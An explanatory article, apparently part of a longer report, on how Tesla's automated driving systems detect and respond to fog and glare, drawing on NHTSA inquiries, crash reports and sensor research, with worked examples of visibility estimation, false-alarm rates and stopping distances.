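A crash report, like a track test result, rarely separates perception from planning, the software that decides how the car should move. NHTSA's finding that FSD lost track of vehicles ahead, or never detected them, is unusually good evidence about perception because it came from Tesla's own responses. Public reports usually lack such detail. OhMyGeek!'s *Tesla confirma que Autopilot estaba activado en dos choques fatales* (2026) describes three fatal crashes for which Tesla withheld the narrative, the software version and whether the road was inside the approved operating area.

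Even in simulation, where every detail is available, the cause of a crash is difficult to identify. *Safe2Drive* (2026) compares SimLingo, a driving system that uses only cameras, with LEAD, which also uses lidar and radar. On 33 routes on stormy nights, SimLingo hit parts of the street layout on 16 routes and LEAD on seven. Each system was blocked on nine. This is consistent with lidar and radar helping in storms, but the systems also have different planners.

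### Recognising that the camera cannot see

When fog is thick enough to hide a car, a network cannot tell whether the road is empty. A monitor for degraded vision can instead estimate how far away the system could see a car. If that distance is 60 m, the automated vehicle should drive as if there might be something at 61 m.

Lidar can provide one estimate of that distance. *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles* describes filters that estimate visibility from the strength of lidar echoes and adjust the detection thresholds. The simplest version compares the road's echo with the echo expected in clear air. If the road 20 m ahead returns 30% of the usual strength, then exp(−2β × 20) = 0.3, so β is 0.03 per metre and visibility is about 100 m. A wet road can be misread as fog, because water reflects much of the pulse away from the sensor.

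Cameras can estimate fog density from contrast in a similar way. Two identical lane markings at different distances should stand out equally from the road in clear air, so a difference in their contrast indicates how dense the fog is. The car has to detect the markings first, which it may fail to do in dust, and at night its headlights complicate the calculation.

Glare is easier to detect because the saturated pixels in a camera image can be counted. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, Tesla said the cameras had failed to distinguish the white side of a lorry's trailer from a bright sky. According to Teslarati, NHTSA was already asking how the car determines that its sensor input is degraded and how it alerts the driver.

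In 2025 Tesla claimed that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the loss of vision in glare. Using the sensor's raw readings could preserve differences in brightness that ordinary image processing discards, except in saturated pixels. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its tests of the technique.

A monitor also has to avoid false alarms. Suppose that vision is degraded in 1% of driving minutes, and that the monitor detects 95% of those minutes but raises a false alarm in 2% of the others. In 10,000 minutes it gives 95 correct alerts and 198 false ones. Drivers will probably start to ignore the alerts if two in three are wrong. With a stricter threshold, the monitor would raise fewer false alarms but miss more of the degraded minutes.

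Reacting to a hazard that isn't there can also cause harm. On the day of its letter about visibility, NHTSA closed an evaluation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). This finding is a reason to accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer missed hazards, at least when the car responds by slowing gently.

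NHTSA's public documents do not give a hit rate or a false-alarm rate for Tesla's monitor. The nine crashes are not enough to calculate either rate, because a drive on which the warning came in time usually produces no crash report.

### Handing over or stopping

A correct warning can still come too late. Suppose a car travels at 65 mph (29 metres per second), its driver needs 2.5 seconds to look up and brake, and the brakes cut its speed by 7 metres per second every second. The car covers 73 m before the brakes act and 60 m while they do, so the warning has to come at least 133 m before a stopped vehicle. If fog hides that vehicle until the car is 100 m away, the system has to warn about the fog itself or slow the car before the vehicle becomes visible. At 53 mph, the same driver could stop within 100 m. In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA asks how long each step takes, from an obscurant coming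 into view to recognition, alert and disengagement.

On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends reports that the driver said he was asleep with Full Self-Driving (FSD) on, but investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility played any part.

Robotaxis have no driver to warn, and Tesla's Cybercab also has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), which reports that Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a few Cybercabs on 3 September 2026. The published guide for emergency crews says that the Cybercab operates at different times of day and in moderate rain, fog or snow, according to UA.News' *Tesla seeks confidentiality for NHTSA Cybercab safety response*.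 "Moderate" could mean a visibility of 500 m or 150 m, which makes the limit harder to check than the Mcity shuttle's cruder wiper rule. *From Modality Performance to Graceful Degradation*, a review of sensor designs, argues that a claim to work in bad weather should specify the conditions, how they were measured, and whether the weather effects were real or added digitally.

Limits can also apply to operating hours. Yeniçağ's *Elon Musk'tan otonom sürüş itirafı* reports that Tesla has adjusted the hours of its Austin robotaxis in stages. It also reports that Musk named small, dark animals on grey asphalt as the main difficulty at night. Such animals have little contrast with the road.

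When a driverless car leaves its permitted conditions, it has to slow down, pull over or stop. Stopping in a traffic lane is dangerous. In October 2025, two Tesla Model 3s with driver assistance engaged were stationary on motorways in Florida and Arizona when vehicles hit them from behind, killing both drivers. The redacted reports do not explain why the cars had stopped, and nothing links the crashes to poor visibility. The danger would be greater in fog, because the drivers behind cannot see far either. Pulling off the road is safer, but the car has to begin while it can still see well enough to find the verge.
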